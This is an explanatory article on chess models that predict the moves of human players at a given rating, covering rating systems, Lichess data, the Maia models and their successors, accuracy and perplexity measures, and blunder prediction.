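# Chess Models That Imitate Players of a Given Rating or a Single Player

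## The task: predicting the move a person will play

Human move prediction in chess means predicting the move a person will make in a given position. It differs from the main aim of computer chess, which is to find the move most likely to win. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks on records of online games, at first to predict the moves of players of a certain strength and later those of specific individuals. Such models can serve as sparring partners that make familiar mistakes, or show a teacher which mistakes a pupil is likely to make. They also provide an unusually clear test of how closely a program can imitate a particular kind of player.

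In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) set out to predict the move a human will make, and then the move a human at a given skill level will make. A chess engine, a program that plays to win, is instead designed to find the move a player should make.

In this invented example, the most likely move depends on the player's rating and is not always the best move. White can capture a pawn, castle, or retreat a bishop. The capture looks natural but loses a piece a few moves later, and the retreat is the best move. Of ten players rated in the 1500s (middling for an online site), six capture, three castle and one retreats. Of ten much stronger players, rated in the 2200s, one captures, two castle and seven retreat. An engine would choose the retreat, but the best prediction for a player in the 1500s is the capture. If the player's rating is unknown, the best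 prediction depends on the mix of players. With equal numbers from the two groups, the retreat leads the capture by eight to seven, but a few more of the weaker players would reverse that.

The task is to predict the individual moves a person will play, which is a stricter goal than matching people's results. A program could score half the points against players rated in the 1500s while choosing moves that hardly any of them would choose. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg make the same point about other kinds of decisions, where a person and a program can be right equally often and still disagree on many cases.

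### Why chess

Programs have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, so an imitator's weakness at chess need not limit how strong a player it can imitate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave this as one reason for choosing chess. Researchers can also use a superhuman engine to measure how much worse a person's move was than the best move, by comparing the engine's evaluations of the two.

People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the servers recorded the positions, the moves and the time spent on each move. Most players also have a rating, on a scale that runs from total amateurs to the world champion, so a researcher can check whether a model of weak players predicts their moves better than those of strong players.

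### Ratings and the Lichess records

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from past results. The standard method is that of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, who devised it for the United States Chess Federation. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, states the formula:

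E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings and E_A is the expected score of player A. If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E_A is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A draw counts as half a point, so the expected score can differ from the chance of winning. For example, a player who wins 60% of such games, draws 32% and loses 8% averages 0.76.

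After each game, the system changes each player's rating by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the constant is 20, the favourite in this example gains about 5 points for a win, while the outsider would gain about 15. The University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) put an adult beginner at roughly 600 and the best engines above 3600. Only 13 people have reached 2800 in the ratings of FIDE, the International Chess Federation.

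Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, adding 300 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who earned it, and even there it can drift. Milvang found that the results of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's own probability tables. In March 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000 to correct them, moving a 1500 player to 1700. Anyone who trains a model of "1500-rated players" therefore has to specify the rating pool and the date of the ratings.

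Most of the research uses ratings from Lichess, a free, open-source chess site. Lichess calculates them with Glicko-2, a system derived from Elo's method. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) wrote that the basic weakness of Elo's method is that it treats every rating as equally precise. Glicko-2 attaches an uncertainty to each one. A new Lichess player starts at 1500 ± 1000, which means that the 95% interval for the player's true rating runs from 500 to 2500. The interval narrows as the player completes games and widens again during a long absence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported in 2020 that the mean rating on the site was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

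Players also agree on a time control, the amount of time each has for the whole game, often with an increment of some seconds that the clock adds after every move. Lichess sorts games by an estimate of their length: the initial time plus 40 times the increment. A game with five minutes and a three-second increment counts as 300 + 120 = 420 seconds. In the site's current rules, set out in Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the formats are:

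| Format | Estimated time per player |
|---|---|
| UltraBullet | under 30 seconds |
| Bullet | 30 seconds to just under 3 minutes |
| Blitz | 3 to just under 8 minutes |
| Rapid | 8 to just under 25 minutes |
| Classical | 25 minutes or more |

The time limits have changed over the years; in 2020, rapid ended at 15 minutes. Each player has a separate rating for each format. Chess.com, another large site, also separates its ratings because short and long games require largely different skills, according to its help page *Why are there different ratings in live chess*. The same person can therefore be rated 1500 at blitz and 1700 at rapid, and a model that treats the two ratings as interchangeable mixes two different measurements.

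By October 2025 Lichess had published 7.14 billion rated games of standard chess. Each row in its dataset, *standard chess games*, contains the players' names and ratings, the time control, the result, the change in each rating and the full list of moves. In one blitz game from 31 December 2012, a player rated exactly 1500, the starting value under Lichess' Glicko-2 system, beat an opponent rated 1541 and gained 196 points, while the opponent lost 8. Some of the ratings that researchers use as labels are therefore very rough estimates of a player's strength.

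### Engines, policies and tree search

Two engines recur throughout this research. Stockfish is the older design, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, still describe it as generally considered the strongest engine available. At the time of the first studies it combined hand-written rules with a tree search. The rules, which human experts had devised, gave any position a score in hundredths of a pawn. The search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to the move that left the best result against the opponent's best defence. (Its developers have since replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network.)

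DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without human games or human rules of evaluation. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The network starts out random and plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search explores continuations, using the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value to evaluate the resulting positions. The search finds better moves than the policy alone, so training adjusts the policy to better match the search's choices and the value to better match the result of the game. Many rounds of this produce superhuman play. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

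To predict human moves, researchers train this kind of network on recorded human games instead of self-play. This is supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. The network receives a position from a real game and outputs its policy. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the move the person made, and repeats this hundreds of millions of times with other positions. It does this whether or not the move was good. If most players rated in the 1500s capture the poisoned pawn, a well-trained policy for that group will give the capture the highest probability.

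McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the policy alone to predict moves, because they found that adding a tree search made it worse at predicting human moves. Tree search favours moves that hold up under further analysis, and people often play moves that do not. Engines designed to play well also matched human moves less often than networks trained on human games. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that versions of Stockfish chose the human's move about 38% of the time and versions of Leela about 43%, against up to 53% for Maia, their set of networks trained on human games.

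### Accuracy and perplexity

Those percentages are move-matching accuracies. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. It ignores everything else in the policy, so many researchers also report perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the moves people played. For N positions in which those probabilities were p₁, p₂, …, p_N:

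perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had given three moves equal probability.

The ten players in the 1500s from the invented position can test two invented models:

| Move | Players who chose it | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
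| Castle | 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Retreat the bishop | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both models rank the capture first, so each predicts six of the ten moves correctly, an accuracy of 60%. Model A's perplexity is (0.60⁶ × 0.30³ × 0.10)^(−1/10), or 2.45, and Model B's is (0.90⁶ × 0.05⁴)^(−1/10), or 3.53. Model B has a higher perplexity than an even guess among the three moves, which would score 3, because it gave the move played a probability of only 5% in the four cases where it was wrong.

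The difference matters for imitation. A program that drew its moves at random according to Model A's probabilities would castle and retreat about as often as the ten players did, while one that used Model B would nearly always capture. Perplexity is also closer to what training optimizes. The usual training target is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the moves that people played, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Accuracy tends to improve as cross-entropy falls, but only as a by-product.

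### Why accuracy cannot reach 100%

A model that sees only the position and the rating band can't exceed 60% accuracy on those ten players, because it has to name one move and four of the ten chose something else. Even Model A, whose probabilities are perfect here because they equal the true frequencies, has a perplexity of 2.45. These limits exist because players with equal ratings have different styles. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) adds that the same person might play a different move if they saw the position again.

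The ceiling on accuracy depends on what information the model has. Suppose the ten players in the 2200s are added to the test. A model that isn't given ratings does best by predicting the retreat for everyone, which is right for 8 of 20 players, or 40%. A model that is given ratings can predict the capture for one group and the retreat for the other, which is right for 13 of 20, or 65%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg concluded that one model with one answer per position cannot come close to perfect accuracy at every skill level, because players of different levels make different moves. Some of the apparent randomness in human moves comes from information the model lacks, so identifying the player or including the game's earlier moves could raise the ceiling further. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from giving their model the seven preceding positions as well as the current one.

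The highest possible accuracy for real games is unknown. Calculating it directly would require many similar players' moves in the same position, but the vast majority of positions occur only once. Those that recur come mostly from the openings and the last stages of games. The 57.1% accuracy that Monroe and colleagues reached in 2026 could therefore be close to the limit or well short of it.

That figure also can't be compared directly with an accuracy from another study, because the choice of test positions affects the result. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built a separate test set for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They left out bullet games, the first ten ply of every game (five moves by each side) and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Monroe and colleagues used 884,049 positions that another team had taken from 2022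 blitz games, excluding the first ten moves of each game. Opening moves are easy to memorise, so a test that keeps more of them is easier.

The accuracy of the first Maia models varied with the test set. They reached as much as 52.9% on one of their own test sets, but 51.6% on the 2022 blitz positions, even when the model closest to each player's rating made the prediction. Comparing the two studies' best figures would therefore understate six years of progress, giving a gain of 4.2 percentage points instead of the 5.5 measured on the same positions.

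## Training a separate model for each rating band

The nine Maia models of 2020 were the first networks to imitate human players of a chosen rating, each trained on games from a single band of 100 rating points. Newer models are more accurate. On the full set of Maia test positions, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) measured 51.2% accuracy for the Maia model closest to each player's rating and 57.2% for Allie, a model from 2024. Maia is still the natural starting point because it gave the first good evidence on whether weaker players simply play good moves with more random errors mixed in, or have typical moves of their own that a model can learn.

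### Weakened engines

Before Maia, people who wanted a human-like opponent usually weakened an engine, most often by limiting its search depth, which is how far ahead it can look. The computer opponent on Lichess, for example, came in eight strengths, each with its own depth limit. Such engines lose to weaker players, so they can match those players' results. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether they also match those players' moves, using 15 versions of Stockfish with depth limits from 1 to 15.

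The versions chose the human's move in 33 to 41% of positions, and every one of them did better on stronger players. Depth 15 matched players in the 1900s about five percentage points more often than players in the 1100s. They ran the same test on eight versions of Leela, saved at different stages of its training, from nearly random to superhuman. (The numbers in their names come from Leela's internal scale, which can't be compared with Lichess ratings.)

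| Engine version | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

The strongest version of Stockfish predicted fairly weak players' moves better than the weaker versions did, even though it plays far better chess than those players. Leela reached higher accuracies, but each version's accuracy was nearly the same for all bands. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't model any of these bands in particular.

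This is probably because these methods give an engine weaknesses that people don't have. A depth-limited Stockfish still checks the replies within its limit, and it scores positions by the same rules as the full engine. A weak player overlooks one-move threats but may also follow a plan well beyond the engine's limit. A half-trained Leela has gaps left over from playing against itself, and there is no reason to expect a person who has played for a year to have the same gaps.

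CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, likened weakened Stockfish to regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in. The engine's choices fit that description, since reducing its search depth from 15 to 1 changed its move in 55% of positions without making its moves typical of weak players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Allie, reports a similar impression from a player who had faced it and contrasted its human mistakes with "Stockfish level 1 making absurd mistakes".

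### Nine sets of games

For Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each band's training set had 12 million games, made up of 20 blocks of 200,000 from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019. They held out December 2019 for testing and drew 10,000 games per band from it, which gave about 500,000 positions each after filtering.

The nine bands cover around 70% of Lichess players, leaving out the lowest and highest rated. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade and colleagues put 1100-rated players at roughly the 20th percentile, and about 10% of players are rated above 2000.

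Both players in a game had to belong to the same band, so every move in the game carried the same label and the opponent's strength hardly varied. But the training data therefore contained no games between, for example, a 1300 player and a 1900 player. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) criticised this in *Maia-2*, because people may play more cautiously or more aggressively depending on who they face.

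McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded bullet and faster games because players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They kept blitz, rapid and classical games together, although Lichess rates each format separately. Tang and colleagues note that a player rated 1800 in rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. Each Maia band therefore covers a somewhat wider range of real strength than 100 points would in a single format.

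The test sets also leave out the first ten ply, to exclude most memorised openings. Later measurements suggest that keeping these moves would lower the accuracy, not inflate it. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) tested a model on 1.1 million positions from rapid games and found an accuracy of 52.1% in the first ten ply, 55.2% over whole games and 62.5% from ply 80 onwards. A player may know an opening by heart, but others with the same rating know different ones, and a model of the whole band has no information about which openings a particular player knows. The better argument for the filter is that recalling an opening is a different activity from choosing a move.

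The last filter removes moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, to avoid near-random moves. For training, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg went further and cut the rest of the game once either player's clock fell below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) measured how much worse players' moves were when they were short of time, a difference that such a filter hides. Players with more than half their time left lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move compared with the engine's best move. With less than 5% left, they lost an average of 136.

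Those hurried moves were worse, but a model without access to the clock still predicted 56.6% of them, compared with 54.2% of moves made with plenty of time. Time trouble usually comes late in the game, when moves are easier to predict anyway. Giving the model the clock raised its accuracy in time trouble by 2.5 points. The filter therefore gives a cleaner picture of considered play, but it leaves Maia with no examples of how people play in time trouble, which is a routine part of online chess.

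The network was small for a chess engine, with six blocks of two convolutional layers, which process the board as a grid. Because consecutive positions are nearly identical, the training program used about one in 32 of a game's moves at a time and shuffled them with moves from other games. Each model trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 1,024 positions, about 410 million positions in all. A much larger network of 24 blocks was only slightly more accurate.

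### Accuracy peaks near the training band

All nine Maia models predicted human moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela across all nine bands. The lowest Maia score, for the 1900 model on players in the 1100s, was 46%, which equals the best result of any engine. Each model also had a single peak, with accuracy falling away on both sides:

| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
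|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia 1100 predicted over 50% of the moves of players in the 1100s, while the model for the 1900s predicted 46%. This gap is evidence that weaker players don't just add random errors to good moves. If they did, the most common move in a position would usually be the same good move at every level, and the model for the 1900s would predict players in the 1100s as well as Maia 1100 does. CSSLab concluded that there is an "1100-rated style", and said that this had surprised them.

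Three of these five models were most accurate one band above the one they were trained on, and Maia 1500 was most accurate two bands above. Only Maia 1900 peaked in its own band. That was also the highest of the nine test bands, but in additional tests on players rated up to 2500, its accuracy did fall above 1900.

One probable cause is that stronger players are easier to predict in general. In Kumar S' tests, accuracy rose from 49.5% for players below 1100 to 57.4% for those in the 1900s. Monroe and colleagues attribute the difference to the inconsistency of weaker players, which puts a lower ceiling on any model's accuracy. A simple formula shows how this moves the peak. Suppose a model trained on band b has the following accuracy on players rated r:

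accuracy(r) = k + c·r − a·(r − b)²

The last term is the penalty for a mismatch in rating, and c·r is the general gain in predictability. The maximum is at r = b + c/(2a), which is above b whenever stronger players are more predictable. The mismatch penalty is flat near its minimum, so even a small c shifts the maximum noticeably.

Another possible cause is that the model's top choice works like a majority vote. If many players in a band make different mistakes, their most common move can be better than the one a typical player in the band chooses. A model that picks the most common move would then match slightly stronger players more often than its own band. On their code page, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give a similar reason for the models playing above their target ratings.

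So far the comparison has been between players: which ones does a given model predict best? Someone who wants to imitate a 1500 player needs the opposite comparison, between models: which one predicts that player best? Tang and colleagues retested three of the 2020 models in this way, on three broad groups of players. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the perplexity, which they measured on a different set of positions:

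| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5%; 5.05 | 50.8%; 4.98 | 48.5%; 4.44 |
| 1600 to 1999 | 49.1%; 5.56 | 52.6%; 5.31 | 52.3%; 4.71 |
| 2000 and above | 45.9%; 6.01 | 50.8%; 5.50 | 53.2%; 4.86 |

The best-matched model has the highest accuracy in each group, and a badly mismatched one scores three to seven points lower. But Maia 1900 has the lowest, and therefore best, perplexity in every group, even for players below 1600. For those players, its top prediction is correct least often, but it gives the moves they play more probability on average than the other models do. Tang and colleagues don't explain this, and the different test positions make the cause hard to identify. The best-matched model is therefore the best choice for predicting the single most likely move, but not necessarily for a program that draws its moves from the model's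 probabilities.

### How much the nine models share

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often two models chose the same move. Maia 1100 agreed with Maia 1300 in 79% of positions, with Maia 1500 in 74%, with Maia 1700 in 69% and with Maia 1900 in 65%. The decline is steady, as one would expect if rating gradually changes which moves people prefer. The last figure is surprisingly high, because by Elo's formula a player rated 800 points higher should score 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 99%, against the weaker one. Models of the two players choose different moves in only about one position in three, so the gap in results comes from a minority of the moves.

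Much of this agreement comes from moves almost anyone would find, such as recapturing a piece. Maia 1900 agreed with Leela 3200, a superhuman engine, in 63% of positions, the highest agreement between any Maia model and any engine. This was only slightly less than its agreement with Maia 1100. The nine models are therefore best understood as variations on a largely shared policy, part of which is competent chess.

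It is less clear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from rating. Two networks trained separately on players of the same strength will still differ somewhat, because training is partly random. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg didn't report how often two models trained on the same band agree, so there is no baseline for the 21% of positions on which Maia 1100 and Maia 1300 differ.

Chance seems to account for a considerable part of the differences between the separately trained models. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily from the lowest Maia model to the highest in only about 1% of positions. In one puzzle, Maia 1700 missed a mate in one that Maia 1100 found. When the researchers used a single model for all ratings, changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, whereas Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 differ on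 35%. The two figures come from different models and positions, but they are some evidence that separate training exaggerates the differences between levels.

Neighbouring levels are also hard to tell apart from the moves. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), Zhong, Huang and Greenberg trained a separate n-gram model for each of seven skill groups. These models predict the next move from the few moves before it. After 16 ply, a selector identified a player's group correctly up to 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven equal groups.

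### Game history and tree search

Two design choices mattered a great deal for Maia's accuracy. One was to give the network the previous 12 ply as well as the current position, which added about three percentage points. Earlier moves can help predict the next one because they show what the player is trying to do and how well they have been playing, even though the best move depends almost entirely on the current position.

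Later tests confirm the effect but differ on its size. Monroe and colleagues found that their small model improved from 54.0% to 55.4% when they added seven earlier positions, and that using 31 added nothing more. The improvement shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. They think history helps by providing information about the player, which is more useful when play is less consistent. Kumar S reports a larger gain of 5.2 points from adding the last 20 moves. But his version without history scored only 47.6%, well below the 53.3% that Tang and colleagues reported for a model that also sees only the current position. A better starting model would probably have gained less.

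The other choice was to leave out tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search with ten rollouts (each of which adds one more line of play), its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. More rollouts made no further difference. In the invented position from the previous section, a deep enough search would show that the popular capture loses a piece and rank it lower, so the program would play better but predict human moves less accurately. This result applies to ordinary AlphaZero-style search. Later researchers adapted the search so that it slightly improves prediction.

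### Which mistakes the models predict

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg broke down the models' accuracy by how good the human's move was. They measured this by using Stockfish at depth 15 to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after the move played than after the best move. All the models were less accurate on worse moves. Maia was more accurate than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including on blunders, the moves that lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They also compared positions with one clearly best move to positions with several good ones. Every model was more accurate when there was one clearly best move, and Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in both kinds of position.

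CSSLab reports that even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. Many blunders are therefore predictable from the position and the rating band. CSSLab suggests that players could use this to tell habitual mistakes, which are worth studying, from one-off accidents.

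The same figure means that Maia may miss up to three quarters of such errors. Kumar S found that his model also systematically underpredicts blunders. He considers this inherent in learning from human games, because blunders are rare and so carry little weight in training. That explanation is doubtful. Suppose 10% of players blunder in some position, spread over three bad moves. A perfect model would give those moves a total probability of 10%, and its top choice would still be a good move. Judged only by its top choice, the model would appear never to predict a blunder.

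Dziwniel and Lu's results support this reading. They sampled moves from their model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely move. In positions where people had almost no time left, the model blundered 11.4% of the time and the people 11.6%. The version without the clock blundered less, at 9.5%, because it had no information about how much time the player had left. Training on human games can therefore reproduce the human blunder rate if the model receives the relevant information and the program samples its moves.

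### Predicting blunders directly

A teacher may want to know whether a pupil is likely to make a mistake of any kind in a position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two of whom later worked on Maia, related the rate of blunders to the difficulty of the position, the player's skill and the time available. It used tablebases, which are databases of positions with known outcomes under perfect play. One of its measures of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 6 of 30 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.2, which is how often someone moving at random would blunder. The paper also looked at the positions that follow bad moves, because a player may find it harder to see that a move is bad if the opponent is likely to err in reply.

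For the 2020 study, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. They used the roughly 10% of Lichess games that had Stockfish evaluations, and converted each evaluation into a chance of winning based on how often players with that evaluation went on to win. The training set contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

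| Model | Position only | Position, ratings, clock and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The residual convolutional network did best, and it resembles the one used for Maia. Most of its accuracy came from the position alone. Adding the players' ratings, the remaining time and the engine's evaluation together raised accuracy by four points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried the Maia models on this task, but the specialised networks did far better.

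A network with 71.7% accuracy on a balanced test would raise many false alarms in real games, where most moves are not blunders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moves are blunders and the network is equally accurate on blunders and other moves. It would flag about 72 of the blunders and 255 of the 900 other moves, so only 22% of its warnings would be followed by a blunder. Some of the other warnings would point to difficult positions that the player handled well.

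Predicting the behaviour of a group was easier. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected about 1.06 million positions that had each occurred more than ten times, and trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered in it. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test set. They suggest that combining many people's decisions averages out some of the noise in individual ones. The positions also differ from those in the individual task, since hardly any come from the middle of the game.

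## Conditioning one model on the players' ratings

The nine Maia models agree on most moves, so a single network should be able to learn the shared part of human play once and use the players' ratings to adjust the rest. In this approach, which researchers call skill conditioning, the network takes the ratings as input along with the position. Maia-2 and Allie (both 2024) and Maia-3 (May 2026) work this way. Unlike the nine separate models, they can also learn from games between players of different strengths.

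### What the rating adds

Suppose a network trains on everyone's games but never receives the ratings. The best it can do is learn the mixture of what players at all levels do in a position:

p(move | position) = Σ p(rating | position) × p(move | position, rating)

The sum runs over the rating bands. For each band, the first factor is its share of the players who reach the position, and the second is how often those players choose the move. In this invented position, weak and strong players arrive in equal numbers and choose between two moves:

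| Players | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 40% |
| Strong | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 40% | 60% |

A model without ratings does best by predicting B for everyone, which is right for 40% of the weak players and 80% of the strong ones, or 60% overall. A model with ratings predicts A for the weak players and B for the strong ones, and is right 70% of the time.

The mixture also depends on how often weak and strong players reach the position. If weak players reached it three times as often as strong ones, A's share would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. Some positions, such as those where someone has just left a queen undefended, come mostly from weaker players' games. A network can learn this without ratings, so the rating adds only information about the player that the network can't infer from the position.

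Information theory gives the exact limit of the gain. A model's cross-entropy equals the entropy of people's moves plus a penalty, which disappears only if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The entropy, written H, is the average of −ln p over the moves people play, where p is the true probability of the move given the available information. The best possible model without ratings therefore has a cross-entropy of H(move | position), and the best one with ratings has H(move | position, rating). The difference between them is the mutual information between the move and the rating, given the position:

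I(move; rating | position) = H(move | position) − H(move | position, rating)

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if players at all levels choose each move equally often. In the example, the entropy without ratings is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6), or 0.673. With ratings, it is 0.673 for the weak players and 0.500 for the strong ones, an average of 0.587. The rating can therefore lower the cross-entropy by at most 0.086, which takes the perplexity from 1.96 to 1.80.

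This gain can leave accuracy unchanged. If the weak players chose B 60% of the time instead of 40%, both models would predict B for everyone and be right 70% of the time, but the model with ratings would still have the lower perplexity, 1.80 instead of 1.84.

It is unclear how large the gain is in real games. Tang and colleagues removed other components of Maia-2 to measure what each contributed, and Monroe and colleagues did the same with Maia-3, but neither team reported results for a version without ratings.

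### Maia-2: an embedding for each band

For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues sorted players by rating into eleven groups, the lowest below 1100 and the highest 2000 and above. Each group has its own embedding, a list of 128 numbers that the network learns during training. The network receives one embedding for the player to move and one for the opponent. Tang and colleagues preferred embeddings to entering the rating as a plain number because players' behaviour doesn't change in proportion to their rating.

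The ratings come in fairly late. A stack of convolutional layers first turns the position into eight grids, each representing some learned feature of the board. Two attention layers then combine these features. In an attention layer, every item has a query, a key and a value, and the match between one item's query and another's key determines how much of the second item's value the first one takes in. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

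Q* = Q + (e_player ⊕ e_opponent) W

Here e_player and e_opponent are the two embeddings, ⊕ joins them into one list, and W is a learned matrix that converts the list to the right size. The convolutional layers therefore process the board identically for a beginner and a master, and the ratings change which of the resulting features affect the choice of move.

Tang and colleagues checked what the attention layers do by training simple linear models to recover chess concepts from the network's internal numbers. When they entered a higher rating, they could better recover Stockfish's evaluation of the position from the numbers after the attention layers. The rating made no such difference for more basic facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen. This fits the idea that weaker players recognise a possible capture but judge the overall position less well than stronger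 players.

They also tried a simpler version that attached the embeddings directly to the features of the position, without the attention layers. Its average accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.7% for the full design trained on the same data. Removing the attention layers also made the network smaller, so the difference may not come only from where the ratings enter. Training the network to predict related facts besides the move itself, including which moves were legal and which piece the person moved, raised accuracy by about 0.65 points.

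Games between players with very different ratings are rare online, so Tang and colleagues selected their training data to include more of them. Their program read games in chunks of 20,000 and kept at most 20 games per chunk for each pairing of rating groups. The resulting training set of 169 million rapid games still had only about 230,000 between players below 1100 and players at 2000 or above. For most groups, it had 4.7 million games between two players in the same group.

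### How much better is one model than nine?

Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 is almost two percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model. But that compares it with Maia 1500 used for every player, whereas anyone using the nine models would pick the one closest to the player's rating. They tested three of the nine, and this table compares Maia-2 with whichever of the three did best in each group:

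| Players' rating | Best of three Maia models | Maia-2, trained on the same games as Maia | Maia-2, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 1999 | 52.6% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of the groups | 52.4% | 52.7% | 53.2% |

Against matched models, Maia-2's lead shrinks to 0.8 points, and to 0.3 when both use the same source of games, so most of the improvement comes from the data. Tang and colleagues attributed 73% of the larger lead they reported to the new design and the rest to the extra data. The lead might be even smaller with all nine models to choose from.

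So on accuracy alone, one conditioned model roughly matches a set of separate ones. It has 23 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training, while the nine separate models have 92 million in total. Maia-2 shows a clearer improvement in perplexity, averaging 4.07 over the three groups against 4.67 for the best single Maia model. As the invented example showed, a model's probabilities can improve without changing its top choice.

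### Allie and Maia-3: interpolating between weak and strong

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach to the ratings in Allie, and Monroe and colleagues adopted it for Maia-3. The network learns only two rating embeddings, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one. Every actual rating is a weighted average of the two. In Maia-3, the weak end stands for a rating of 0 and the strong end for 5000, so the embedding for a rating k is:

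e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000, so the embedding is 0.7 times the weak one plus 0.3 times the strong one. Allie's weak and strong embeddings stand for ratings of 500 and 3000, so the same player gets weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This difference means little in itself, because both networks learn their weak and strong embeddings, and either scale can describe the same straight line.

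In Maia-2, players rated 1500 and 1599 have the same embedding, while a player rated 1600 has a different one. All players rated 2000 or above, including the best in the world, share one embedding, so the model can't distinguish between them. With interpolation, the embeddings for 1599 and 1600 are almost identical, and those for 2000 and 2700 are far apart. Zhang and colleagues considered a separate embedding for every exact rating. They rejected it because each embedding would have too few games to learn from and the network would have no built-in information that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000.

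Linear interpolation is compatible with Tang and colleagues' point that behaviour doesn't change in proportion to rating, because the later layers can respond to the embedding in a non-linear way. Monroe and colleagues note that a plain number would have given the network the same capacity. They chose embeddings partly because the same input could later represent an individual player's style. Nobody has compared the two methods in otherwise identical networks, so Maia-3's higher accuracy is not evidence that interpolation is better.

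### Coherence across levels

A player who improves from 1100 to 1900 should usually become steadily more likely to find the correct move. The separate Maia models often don't show this pattern, because each was trained independently on its own set of games. In a test of 100,000 positions, Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in about 1% of positions for the separate models and 27% for Maia-2.

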